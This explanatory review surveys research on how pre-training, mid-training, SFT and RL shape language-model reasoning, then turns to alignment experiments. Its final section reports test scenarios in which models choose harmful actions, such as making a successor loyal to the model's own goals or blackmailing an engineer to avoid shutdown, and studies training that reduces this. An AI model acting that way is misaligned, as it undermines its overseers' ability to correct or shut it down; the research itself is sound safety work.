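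Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions by using another language model as the judge. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL version, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, which are easier sets, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

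The judge was a small model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had it check each solution several times and inspected some of its decisions by hand, but it may still favour reasoning that resembles its own. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming. Guessing can't easily explain that result either, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

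Wen and colleagues also explain how checking only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses contain correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. Then 26% of responses have the right answer. With large groups, GRPO gives the correctly reasoned responses an average advantage of +1.46 and the others −0.36.

The training signal disappears once nearly every answer is right, because the advantages are then zero. This may explain a result from a repeat of the DAPO training. After 180 steps, the model answered almost all the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

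### Longer runs and problems at the edge

Another objection is that the RL runs were too short or their data too narrow. Wen and colleagues cite ProRL, a project on prolonged RL, which suggested that earlier runs covered only one domain and stopped before the model had explored much. ProRL reported new reasoning patterns, but also some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with RL for mathematics and code, whose developers reported statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts.

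More steps alone don't guarantee expansion, as the Omni-MATH table shows. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems to find changes that don't show up in the total. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL, but as training went on, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

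Some of these problems could have changed category by chance. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so the problem would look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next about a fifth of the time, even without training. The rise in pass@256 is therefore stronger evidence than the individual problems that changed category.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. In its simplified account, a model that draws few samples can converge on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare right one. A base model gains most from extra attempts on such problems, which would explain why it overtakes the RL model at large k.

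### Getting the gains without training

If RL only sharpens a base model, a better way of sampling from that model might achieve the same result. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete response to a power, which makes likely responses even more likely.

Sharpening whole responses differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so A becomes the more likely opening. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so B remains more likely. Sharpening whole responses therefore favours an opening that leads to one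 very likely solution.

No program can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes part of a response, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to the probability the model assigns to each version, and repeats this many times. Without training or a checker, the method nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while keeping more variety across attempts. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

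In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no SFT, then tested it on MATH-500 and 120 AIME problems. On MATH-500, Karan and Du's method raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL. On the AIME problems, which are harder, the method did no better than always choosing the most likely token.

The researchers then let the base model write, but borrowed the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This happened at about 4% of positions:

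| How the response was written | AIME pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then the base model's likeliest token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| RL model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

A few borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from RL, and one opening word recovered 35%. The borrowed tokens also changed the text that followed, and responses grew to nearly twice the base model's length. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model.

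These results distinguish two meanings of "sharpening": raising pass@1 without raising pass@k, and making the base model's most likely text more likely. RL may do the first while doing more than the second. On the AIME problems, the right choices at the few important positions were often not the base model's first choice, and the RL model learned from the reward which ones to favor.

### Instruction data in base models

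Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a base model expanded what the model could solve, while RL after SFT only sharpened what it could already do. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models seem to contradict this, because they skipped SFT and RL still only sharpened them. Their programming and image models started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, so the sharpening there is less surprising.

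One possible explanation is that the mathematics models, even without a separate SFT stage, had seen instructions and worked reasoning in their mid-training data, as Olmo 3 had. Zhang, Lu and colleagues saw signs of such data in Qwen3-4B-Base, which sometimes continued the layout of a chat instead of solving the problem. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who traced the "Alright" opening to Qwen3's training data. RL may therefore work partly by finding the words that trigger reasoning the model learned earlier.

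This can't be confirmed for the Qwen2.5 models, because their developer hasn't disclosed the training data. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same crossover, so the explanation would have to apply to it too. A simpler explanation is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the base models in the other study needed more than that to catch up.

### Mid-training followed by RL

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about earlier data by doing the mid-training themselves. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did so with seven base models from four families, ranging from 3 to 24 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat, including long worked reasoning. For three of the models, the researchers measured the effect of each stage on 200 MATH500 problems that they had kept out of RL, with eight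 attempts at each:

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Mid-training accounts for most of the gain in the first two models, but Nemotron-H got worse after mid-training and then improved with RL. Runwal and colleagues suggest that the long reasoning it had just learned interfered with its tendency to solve problems directly, and that RL resolved the conflict. The drop may depend on the test setup, because in their main evaluation, which used a different one, mid-training raised the same model's MATH500 score from 49.5% to 76.6%.

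Mid-training data also affected how much RL could improve the model. After RL on mathematics and code, Granite scored 52.9% on the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond when its mid-training had included science data, compared with 35.5% when it had not. Adding science problems to the RL data instead made almost no difference.

RL applied directly to the base models was much less effective, and three of the four models tested stayed near zero on the AIME. But Runwal and colleagues had selected the mathematics problems for RL by testing the mid-trained Granite model and keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model would probably have failed almost all of them, so RL would have had few correct answers to reinforce. An easier set of problems might have made direct RL look better. They acknowledge that selecting problems for each model separately would probably improve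 results.

Mid-training can improve tool use as well as mathematics. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20.3 billion tokens about using software tools, including manuals, code and worked examples. This training improved the models' results on three tool-use benchmarks, whether it was followed by SFT alone or by SFT and RL.

### Changes in weights and representations

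Runwal and colleagues also looked inside the models. They counted the weights, the individual parameters, that changed by more than 1% in each stage:

| Stage | Granite-3.3 | Nemotron-H |
|---|---|---|
| Base to mid-training | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Mid-training to RL | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Base directly to RL | 4.0% | 5.8% |

In Granite, the total distance the weights moved was 580 times as large during mid-training as during RL. In Nemotron-H, it was 370 times as large.

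These measurements suggest that the amount a model's weights change is a poor measure of how much it learns, so they don't show that mid-training teaches it hundreds of times as much. RL changed about the same share of weights with and without mid-training, yet it helped much more after mid-training. Granite's weights also moved almost equally far whether or not mid-training included science data, although the two versions differed by 17 points on GPQA-Diamond after RL. The direction of the change mattered, and a count of changed weights does not measure direction.

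The learning rate affects these counts too. *OctoThinker* used a peak learning rate 30 times higher in mid-training than in RL, so similar gradients would have moved the weights much further in mid-training. The counts still show that RL can produce large gains with small changes to the weights, which fits the earlier finding that RL needs only a tiny adapter.

The researchers then fed the same texts to the models before and after RL and compared their representations, the lists of numbers inside a model that encode what it has read. Their similarity measure equals 1 when two models arrange a set of texts in the same way relative to one another. The similarity between the versions before and after RL was above 0.998 in every layer of all three models tested. Mid-training changed the representations much more, with a similarity as low as 0.41 in one layer of Nemotron-H on mathematics problems.

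So RL barely changed how the models encode text in general. But the measure averages over all tokens, and the texts weren't the models' own solutions. If RL mainly changes a model's decisions at a few positions, as the experiment with borrowed tokens suggests, the average would barely change.

### Why one RL recipe worked on Qwen and failed on Llama

Whether RL works can depend on the starting model. *OctoThinker* applied the same GRPO recipe, with 16 responses per problem, to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen's responses gradually grew longer and its scores improved substantially. Llama began its responses with a boxed final answer, then repeated itself up to the 4,096-token limit, and its scores fell or barely improved.

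To find out what Llama lacked, the researchers gave it 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different data and repeated the RL:

- **Mathematical web pages:** A carefully refined collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro, led to large gains from RL. Another collection, FineMath-4plus, led to only small gains, and the repetition continued.
- **Worked solutions:** Making short solutions a tenth of the data didn't help by itself. Long solutions with more reflection helped considerably but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in score.
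- **Instructions:** Adding just 1% of instruction data made the short solutions useful and kept response lengths steadier. It also improved results with long solutions for a time, but didn't prevent the later collapse.

With mid-training extended to 220 billion tokens, Llama models performed about as well after RL as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Some of the benefit appeared only after RL, not in tests of the base model.

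The two families may differ because some base models already have useful reasoning habits. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite Gandhi and colleagues (2025) for evidence that base models can already check their work and backtrack, and Venhoff and colleagues for the idea that RL mainly teaches a model when to do so. In their own experiment, the RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Inserting such words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the RL model's later choices, so the timing or what follows the word seems to matter more than the word itself.

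### Random rewards and test problems in the training data

RL can also seem to teach a model something when it has only brought out an answer the model had memorised. Karan and Du mention work by Shao and colleagues (2025) that used random rewards. A random reward carries no information about the task, so any real improvement must come from what the model already contains.

Random rewards can favour whatever the model already tends to write, because of the clipping in GRPO and PPO. The upward and downward pushes from a random reward cancel on average, but clipping can upset this balance when a trainer makes several updates on the same responses. A common setting puts the limits at 20% above and 20% below a token's old probability. A token that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the upper limit, while the downward push stops at 72%. A token that starts at 5% has limits of 6% and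 4%, so it has equal room to move either way.

If mid-training included the test problems, the model may tend to write the solutions it memorised. Suppose it recites the solution in 40% of its attempts and fails in the rest. If training with a reward raised that share to 90%, its score would more than double, although it would have learned no mathematics from the reward. A model that hadn't seen the problems might gain nothing from the same training.

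Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out such memorisation for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500 and AMC23, so they give more weight to AIME 2025, a test published after the model's training data ended. Runwal and colleagues similarly tested two models on AIME 2026, which appeared after all their training runs had finished. Both models improved on it during RL, so memorised test answers can't explain those gains.

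### Which stage makes responses less varied

A model that gives nearly the same response every time gains little from extra attempts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 to find out when this happens. They took 13 models with 7 billion parameters, generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. They removed the reasoning first and compared only the final answers. These are the average changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

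| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | Preference training | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL directly from the base model) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

For the Think model, SFT caused nearly all the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since all the SFT responses came from just two models. The Instruct model started from the Think model after SFT, and its own SFT restored some variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. Preference training then removed much of that restored variety.

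The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity but improved little on some tasks. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. A run that changes a model more might also narrow it more. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, RL without SFT nearly doubled AIME pass@1, while the number of different openings among 16 responses fell from 15.6 to 3.2. RL can therefore narrow a model without SFT, at least in how the model starts its solutions.

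Some loss of diversity is desirable, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another and removing them makes responses more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect by measuring diversity among correct responses alone. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On precise instructions, 83% remained, so the range of correct responses had also narrowed.

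Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its repeated attempts also added little new information. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same method made every model less accurate because the models' attempts tended to repeat the misconception.

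## Experiments that combine both signals in one stage

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it added a next-token prediction loss on pre-training text to the RL stage to limit the drop in public benchmark scores caused by RL. A model needs some training on prediction before RL, because RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. But this isn't a reason to delay RL until pre-training ends, or to stop training on prediction once RL begins.

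Bansal and colleagues showed that standard RL can work after only a few billion tokens of pre-training. They describe their experiments as a precursor to using RL in pre-training itself. Using RL there would require a reward for ordinary text, which rarely comes with an answer to check.

### Rewarding a correct next token

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each next token as the answer to a question. Suppose a text reads "To find 17 x 24, split 24 into 20 and 4. Then multiply 17 by". The model reasons in words about what might come next and ends with a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text's continuation, "20", and 0 otherwise. The model tries eight times at each position, and GRPO makes the responses with correct predictions more likely.

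Any text can supply RL problems in this way. But many texts have several reasonable continuations, as *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) points out, and only one earns the reward. The reward also changes which predictions are best. If 60% of solutions continue with "Split" and 40% with "Multiply", ordinary prediction training teaches the model to assign those probabilities, while an exact-match reward is highest on average if the model always predicts "Split".

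Despite the name, the experiment didn't begin with an untrained model. Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They trained it for 1,000 steps on 4,428 competition problems with solutions, using a smaller model to select positions where the next token was hard to predict. They then measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly:

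| Model and method | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% only brought reasoning up to the level of direct prediction. The remaining gain of three or four points required much more computation. A later study measured an average of 872 tokens per response for this method. With eight responses per position, the model would write about 7,000 tokens to learn from one token of text, whereas a model trained by ordinary prediction learns from every token it reads.

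On 200 mathematics questions, the model trained with the new method scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2% for the original. RL on a further 256 questions raised these scores to 58.3% and 52.7%, so the gap between the models grew only slightly, from 5.1 to 5.6 points. Training the original model on the same texts with ordinary prediction cut its score to 10.7%, probably because the published solutions lack the long reasoning that the model relied on. This drop makes ordinary prediction a weak baseline for judging the new method.

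### Rewarding a thought that improves prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the exact match with a graded score. The model writes a thought before the next token, and the reward measures how much the thought helped:

reward = log P(next token | context, thought) − log P_avg(next token | context)

P_avg comes from a copy of the model whose parameters are a slowly updated average of the model's recent parameters. This copy predicts the token without first generating a thought. Suppose the next token is "408" and the averaged model gives it a probability of 0.2. A thought that works through the multiplication might raise the probability to 0.5, for a reward of log (0.5 / 0.2), or +0.92. A misleading thought that lowers it to 0.1 gets a reward of −0.69. RL then makes the tokens of the first thought more likely and those of the second less likely.

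The averaged model has to lag slightly behind the current one. If it stayed frozen, the two would become too different to compare usefully, and if it matched the current model exactly, the rewards would shrink towards zero.

On average, the reward equals the reduction in prediction loss that the thought causes. RLP therefore grades text that the model wrote, but it bases the grade on prediction loss, as pre-training does, and needs no checker. It also avoids the problem with "Split" and "Multiply", because the best thought leads the model to give each word its true probability. RLP computes its weight updates only from the thought tokens and includes no ordinary prediction loss.

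RLP also takes a lot of compute. The model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to only one randomly chosen token per document. A run on 170 million tokens of text used as much compute as ordinary prediction on 6 billion. Shorter thoughts would take less compute, but with a 64-token limit the trained model scored far below its base model.

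They compared the methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using an average of mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Additional training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.2% |
| Prediction on 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Prediction on 6 billion tokens, same compute as RLP | 38.0% |
| RLP on 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

In a separate comparison with the exact-match reward, also at equal compute, RLP averaged 42.9% and the exact-match reward 35.7%.

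The strongest result for grading before post-training is RLP's lead over ordinary prediction at equal compute, but it is less clear how much of that lead lasts. In a longer run on a billion tokens, RLP led ordinary prediction by 5.2 points before post-training but by only 2.6 points after both models had the same SFT and RL. The lead in points therefore halved, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains "compound" with post-training. The baseline in this run saw as much text as the RLP model, so it used much less compute.

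RLP's lead shrank more after post-training in a larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The researchers applied RLP on 250 million tokens to a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, and compared the result with the same model after 20 trillion tokens of ordinary training. The RLP model scored 61.3% against 42.8% before post-training, and 68.1% against 65.3% afterward. On the science benchmarks, the post-trained model without RLP scored two points higher when the researchers averaged over several sampled answers.

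Before post-training, RLP had raised the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 54% to 79%. RLP used probably too little text to teach the model that much knowledge. It more likely taught the model to reason before answering, which SFT on worked reasoning also teaches.

RLP also raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.7% to 65.0% with a billion tokens. All of these runs came after trillions of tokens of ordinary prediction. They suggest that grading can start before pre-training ends, but they don't test whether it could replace most of pre-training.

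### Keeping prediction for the easier tokens

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, argue that the method of Dong and colleagues really belongs to mid-training, since it starts from a model that can already reason. They also object that it ignores the many tokens that are easy to predict. Their own method applies RL to a few selected tokens and ordinary prediction to the rest:

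loss = RL loss + 0.1 × prediction loss

Training moves gradually from easier to harder tokens. A second reward favors reasoning close to a target length, which falls from 800 tokens to 160 during the run. The trained models used about 190 tokens per response, roughly a fifth as many as with the earlier method.

The paper reports an improvement of up to 64.91% in next-token accuracy over Reinforcement Pre-Training, but that figure compares models built on different base models. On the same base model, accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 35.9% for the earlier method, a relative improvement of about 31%. Without the prediction loss, accuracy fell to 33.8%, so the other changes alone didn't beat the earlier method. The prediction loss clearly helped here, but it directly trains next-token accuracy, which is what the test measured.

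Tian and colleagues then ran RL on mathematics problems. Their model reached 54.7%, the original model 51.0%, and the model from Reinforcement Pre-Training 48.5%. Dong and colleagues, however, had found Reinforcement Pre-Training to be a better starting point for RL than the original model. The length limits may explain part of the disagreement. Dong and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens in their tests, but Tian and colleagues allowed only 4,096 in this experiment, which favours a model trained to reason briefly.

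*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) proposes a way to prepare a model for RL without having it write thoughts during pre-training. The method treats ordinary next-token prediction as a one-step RL problem with a reward built into the loss. It changes the reward for the correct token and penalises wrong tokens according to their rank, to control how varied the model's output is when RL begins.

### On-policy distillation

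In on-policy distillation, the score for each token that the student writes comes from a teacher model, not from a supplied text:

score = log P(token | teacher) − log P(token | student)

Suppose the student writes "17 x 4 = 78", giving "78" a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives it 0.01. The score for "78" is then −3.9. Tokens on which the two models agree score about zero, so training mostly corrects the mistake.

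Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* quotes a comparison by the Qwen team on an 8-billion-parameter model. RL raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 processor-hours. RL left pass@64 unchanged at 90.0%, but distillation raised it to 93.3%, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem test.

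The tenfold reduction in compute doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, which included RL. The student had also learned from other models' responses by ordinary next-token prediction before either run began. On-policy distillation therefore takes little compute to pass on an ability that some model already has, but it can't replace the RL that first produced that ability.

### Mixing mid-training data into pre-training and RL

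Song and colleagues tested the order of training most directly. One form of RL uses the same loss as next-token prediction, so they could mix web text, worked solutions and the model's own correct responses in the same batches and change the proportions during training. Conventional training is the special case that uses one source at a time.

Researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of web and other text. For mid-training, they generated 510 million tokens of solutions to logic puzzles about people living on different floors of a tower. The solutions used simple references such as "Ethan's best friend" and "the person on the lowest floor". The RL puzzles then combined such references, as in "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". One set of RL puzzles involved up to 9 people, as in mid-training, and another involved up to 11.

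In the staged runs, the model finished pre-training, trained on the worked solutions for one, two or four passes, and then went through RL. In the mixed runs, the last fifth of pre-training included the solutions, which made up 3% to 33% of each batch. During RL, each update combined 512 of the model's own responses with 4 to 64 worked solutions.

The best mixed runs beat the best staged run, which solved 24.5% of the smaller test puzzles and 16.9% of the larger ones on the first attempt. They also did better on 12-person puzzles, which no run had trained on. Mixing generally worked better when more of the solutions appeared during pre-training.

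The mixed runs used different amounts of compute, so Song and colleagues also compared the best results at each total compute budget. Separate stages gave the highest accuracy at intermediate budgets, and mixing gave the highest at the smallest and largest. On the 12-person puzzles, mixing did better at almost every budget. For pass@16 on the other puzzles, the paper's main text is inconsistent with an appendix about which approach used compute better.

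The scores before RL were a poor guide to the scores after it:

| Training before RL | Familiar patterns, pass@1 | New combinations, pass@1 | New combinations, pass@16 | Larger puzzles, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, most solutions | 52.0% | 1.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Staged, two passes, higher learning rate | 87.0% | 1.9% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| Staged, one pass, lower learning rate | 65.2% | 2.1% | 16.0% | 0.6% |

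The mixed model was much worse on the patterns in the worked solutions, but it solved more of the larger puzzles when given 16 attempts. That fits the idea that RL depends on occasional successes, but the two staged models fit it less well. The model in the last row had the better pass@16 on new combinations, yet RL raised its pass@1 on them only to 12.2%, half the other staged model's score. Pass@k was a good guide to the results of RL in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, but not for these two models.

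The advantage of mixing may be smaller than the best results suggest. Song and colleagues compared 25 combinations of mixing proportions with 6 staged configurations, with two RL runs of each. Chance is likely to inflate the best of 25 results more than the best of 6.

### What the models retained

The staged models in the puzzle experiment became much worse at predicting pre-training text. The loss on held-out pre-training text was 2.54 nats per token before mid-training and stayed at that level in the mixed models. The staged model that did best after RL had a loss of 12.4 before RL, which is worse than the 10.8 of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Even the staged model that forgot least had a loss of 4.1.

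The staged models had trained only on puzzle solutions during mid-training. Real recipes usually include general text as well. Web pages and PDFs, for example, made up about a third of Olmo 3's mid-training mix. The comparison therefore shows the danger of dropping general text altogether, but a separate mid-training stage that kept some might not cause the same damage.

A second experiment used a more realistic baseline. Song and colleagues pre-trained a 760-million-parameter model on 355 billion tokens and mid-trained it on 18 billion tokens of varied data. They then prepared a further 240 million tokens of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning. The staged model trained on this data before RL on mathematics, while the mixed models received some of it during RL:

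| Measure | Before RL | RL only | Staged | 2% mixed in | 5% mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, pass@1 | 12.2% | 24.8% | 24.2% | 24.0% | 23.9% |
| Mathematics, pass@32 | 57.7% | 68.9% | 68.6% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| Coding, pass@1 | 16.5% | 20.3% | 20.6% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 51.0% | 50.2% | 53.0% | 67.0% | 65.1% |
| Change in loss on mid-training text | – | +0.07 | +0.05 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

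Mixing hardly changed the mathematics scores. It greatly improved the science score and lowered the loss on mid-training text, but it removed the improvement in coding that mathematical RL otherwise produced. The coding score also depended on the timing of the mixing. It was 18.9% when the proportion started at 2% and fell to zero halfway through RL, and 16.5% when the proportion stayed at 0.5%, although both schedules were set to have the same average.

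A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't reproduce these benefits. A strong penalty reduced forgetting but substantially lowered the mathematics scores. The penalty can only keep the model near its starting point, whereas training on more text can also teach it something.

Adding pre-training text during RL, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gave less encouraging results in the puzzle experiment. It lowered the loss on pre-training text in all eight configurations tested. But average scores on general benchmarks never rose by as much as 0.7 points, and puzzle scores fell in most comparisons.

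The mixed models were better at learning a new subject later. Song and colleagues took the models trained on mathematics and gave them all the same RL on programming problems, with no other text mixed in. The mixed models began with lower coding scores than the staged model but overtook it:

| Earlier training | HumanEval+, pass@1 | HumanEval+, pass@16 | MBPP+, pass@1 | MBPP+, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
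| Staged | 22.9% | 45.1% | 29.8% | 52.1% |
| 2% mixed in | 24.1% | 44.5% | 31.8% | 56.9% |
| 5% mixed in | 25.0% | 47.0% | 32.7% | 58.5% |

HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so a two-point lead there is about three problems. The lead on MBPP+, which has 378, is more convincing, especially at 16 attempts. After RL, both mixed models also overtook the staged model in pass@1 on questions about subjects such as physics, business and history.

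### Whether the staged baselines were strong enough

Other methods mix the signals after pre-training by combining expert solutions with RL in a single stage. The software bugs that Limozin and colleagues found gave these methods an unfair advantage over the SFT baselines. The bugs weakened the baselines much more because the mixed methods used different software, which didn't have the more serious bug.

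Poor settings for the SFT baseline also made one method, SRFT, look better than it was. The baseline's learning rate was a tenth of the rate used in the other studies. With better settings, Limozin and colleagues raised the SFT score from 48.3 to 53.8, which cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

They compared the methods on mathematics and on three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Method | How it combines the signals | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
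|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Adds expert solutions to the groups used by GRPO | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | Gives the model the start of an expert solution to finish | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | Uses SFT when every response fails, and RL otherwise | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | Applies both losses to every batch | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| SFT, then RL | Uses separate stages | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |

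The Qwen and Llama scores for the mixed methods come from the methods' developers, except for LUFFY's Llama scores. SFT followed by RL won clearly in mathematics, but SRFT remained ahead on the other subjects.

Separate stages could also take less compute. The version with only 50 steps of RL used about 55% as much as LUFFY. SFT takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write several responses to each question. After SFT, the Qwen model was already earning more than 80% of the available reward when RL began. Neither of the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran reached that level in 500 steps.

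On Llama, whose base model rarely solved the problems, grading started too early in the mixed methods, and the expert solutions in the mix didn't make up for that. Song and colleagues avoided this problem in their larger experiment by completing pre-training and mid-training before mixing any text into RL. Their finding that continuing some prediction during RL can preserve other abilities is therefore compatible with Limozin and colleagues' finding that enough prediction before RL is valuable.

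Limozin and colleagues note that a mixed stage might still help if it starts from a properly trained SFT model. None of the methods they examined had been tested this way, because their developers presented mixing as a replacement for separate stages.

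## Experiments on values and conduct

Most of the experiments so far tested mathematics, code or puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Developers also train models to follow rules, admit what they don't know and avoid deceiving people, which they call alignment. Either signal could affect such conduct. A base model learns from its training text how AI assistants usually act, and it may act the same way when it plays an assistant. Grading makes any conduct that raises the score more likely, including conduct the developer didn't intend.

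### Documents about AI in pre-training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the safe action in the other's.

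The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. These are the shares of harmful choices:

| Material about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
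| Extra documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about safe AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the stronger result, because the scores in the first column partly reflect practice on similar cases. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like each of those scenarios. But choosing the better of two written options is still much easier than behaving well in a long task.

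All four models then went through the same SFT and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model whose pre-training included text about safe AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. So pre-training supplied some of the model's conduct, as well as the knowledge and capabilities attributed to it under the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model whose pre-training included text about harmful AI also did better than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain if models simply copy the AIs described in their training text.

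Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. A developer could therefore add them in mid-training without repeating pre-training.

### Documents about intended conduct in mid-training

Fine-tuning examples can cover only a small share of the situations a model will meet, and they often fit several motives. A model that learns to refuse requests for fake invoices may have learned to be honest, or only to be careful with invoices. Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced Model Spec Midtraining in 2026 to settle the motive in advance. The model first trains by next-token prediction on documents that describe how it should behave, and then on example responses. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, credit Li and colleagues with first showing that such documents can steer what a model learns from ambiguous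 examples and improve its conduct in situations the examples don't cover.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report similar experiments at Anthropic, which has written a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave. One test puts the model in a fictional company that is about to shut it down, and gives it evidence of an engineer's affair that it could use for blackmail. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

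When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the documents as questions and answers, the model learned the constitution less well, even though training used next-token prediction on both versions. They suggest this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while chat examples mainly teach them how to use what they have already learned.

They also tried SFT on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptations similar to those in the tests. This lowered the average rate of harmful actions from 22% to only 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions about ethics and removed the instructions before training. The new responses discussed the model's values more, and the rate fell to about 3%. A check on the action alone would have given both sets of responses the same score, but SFT trains the model to predict every token, including the reasons for the action.

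The benefit of the documents lasted through a later RL stage. But that stage rewarded harmless conduct, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

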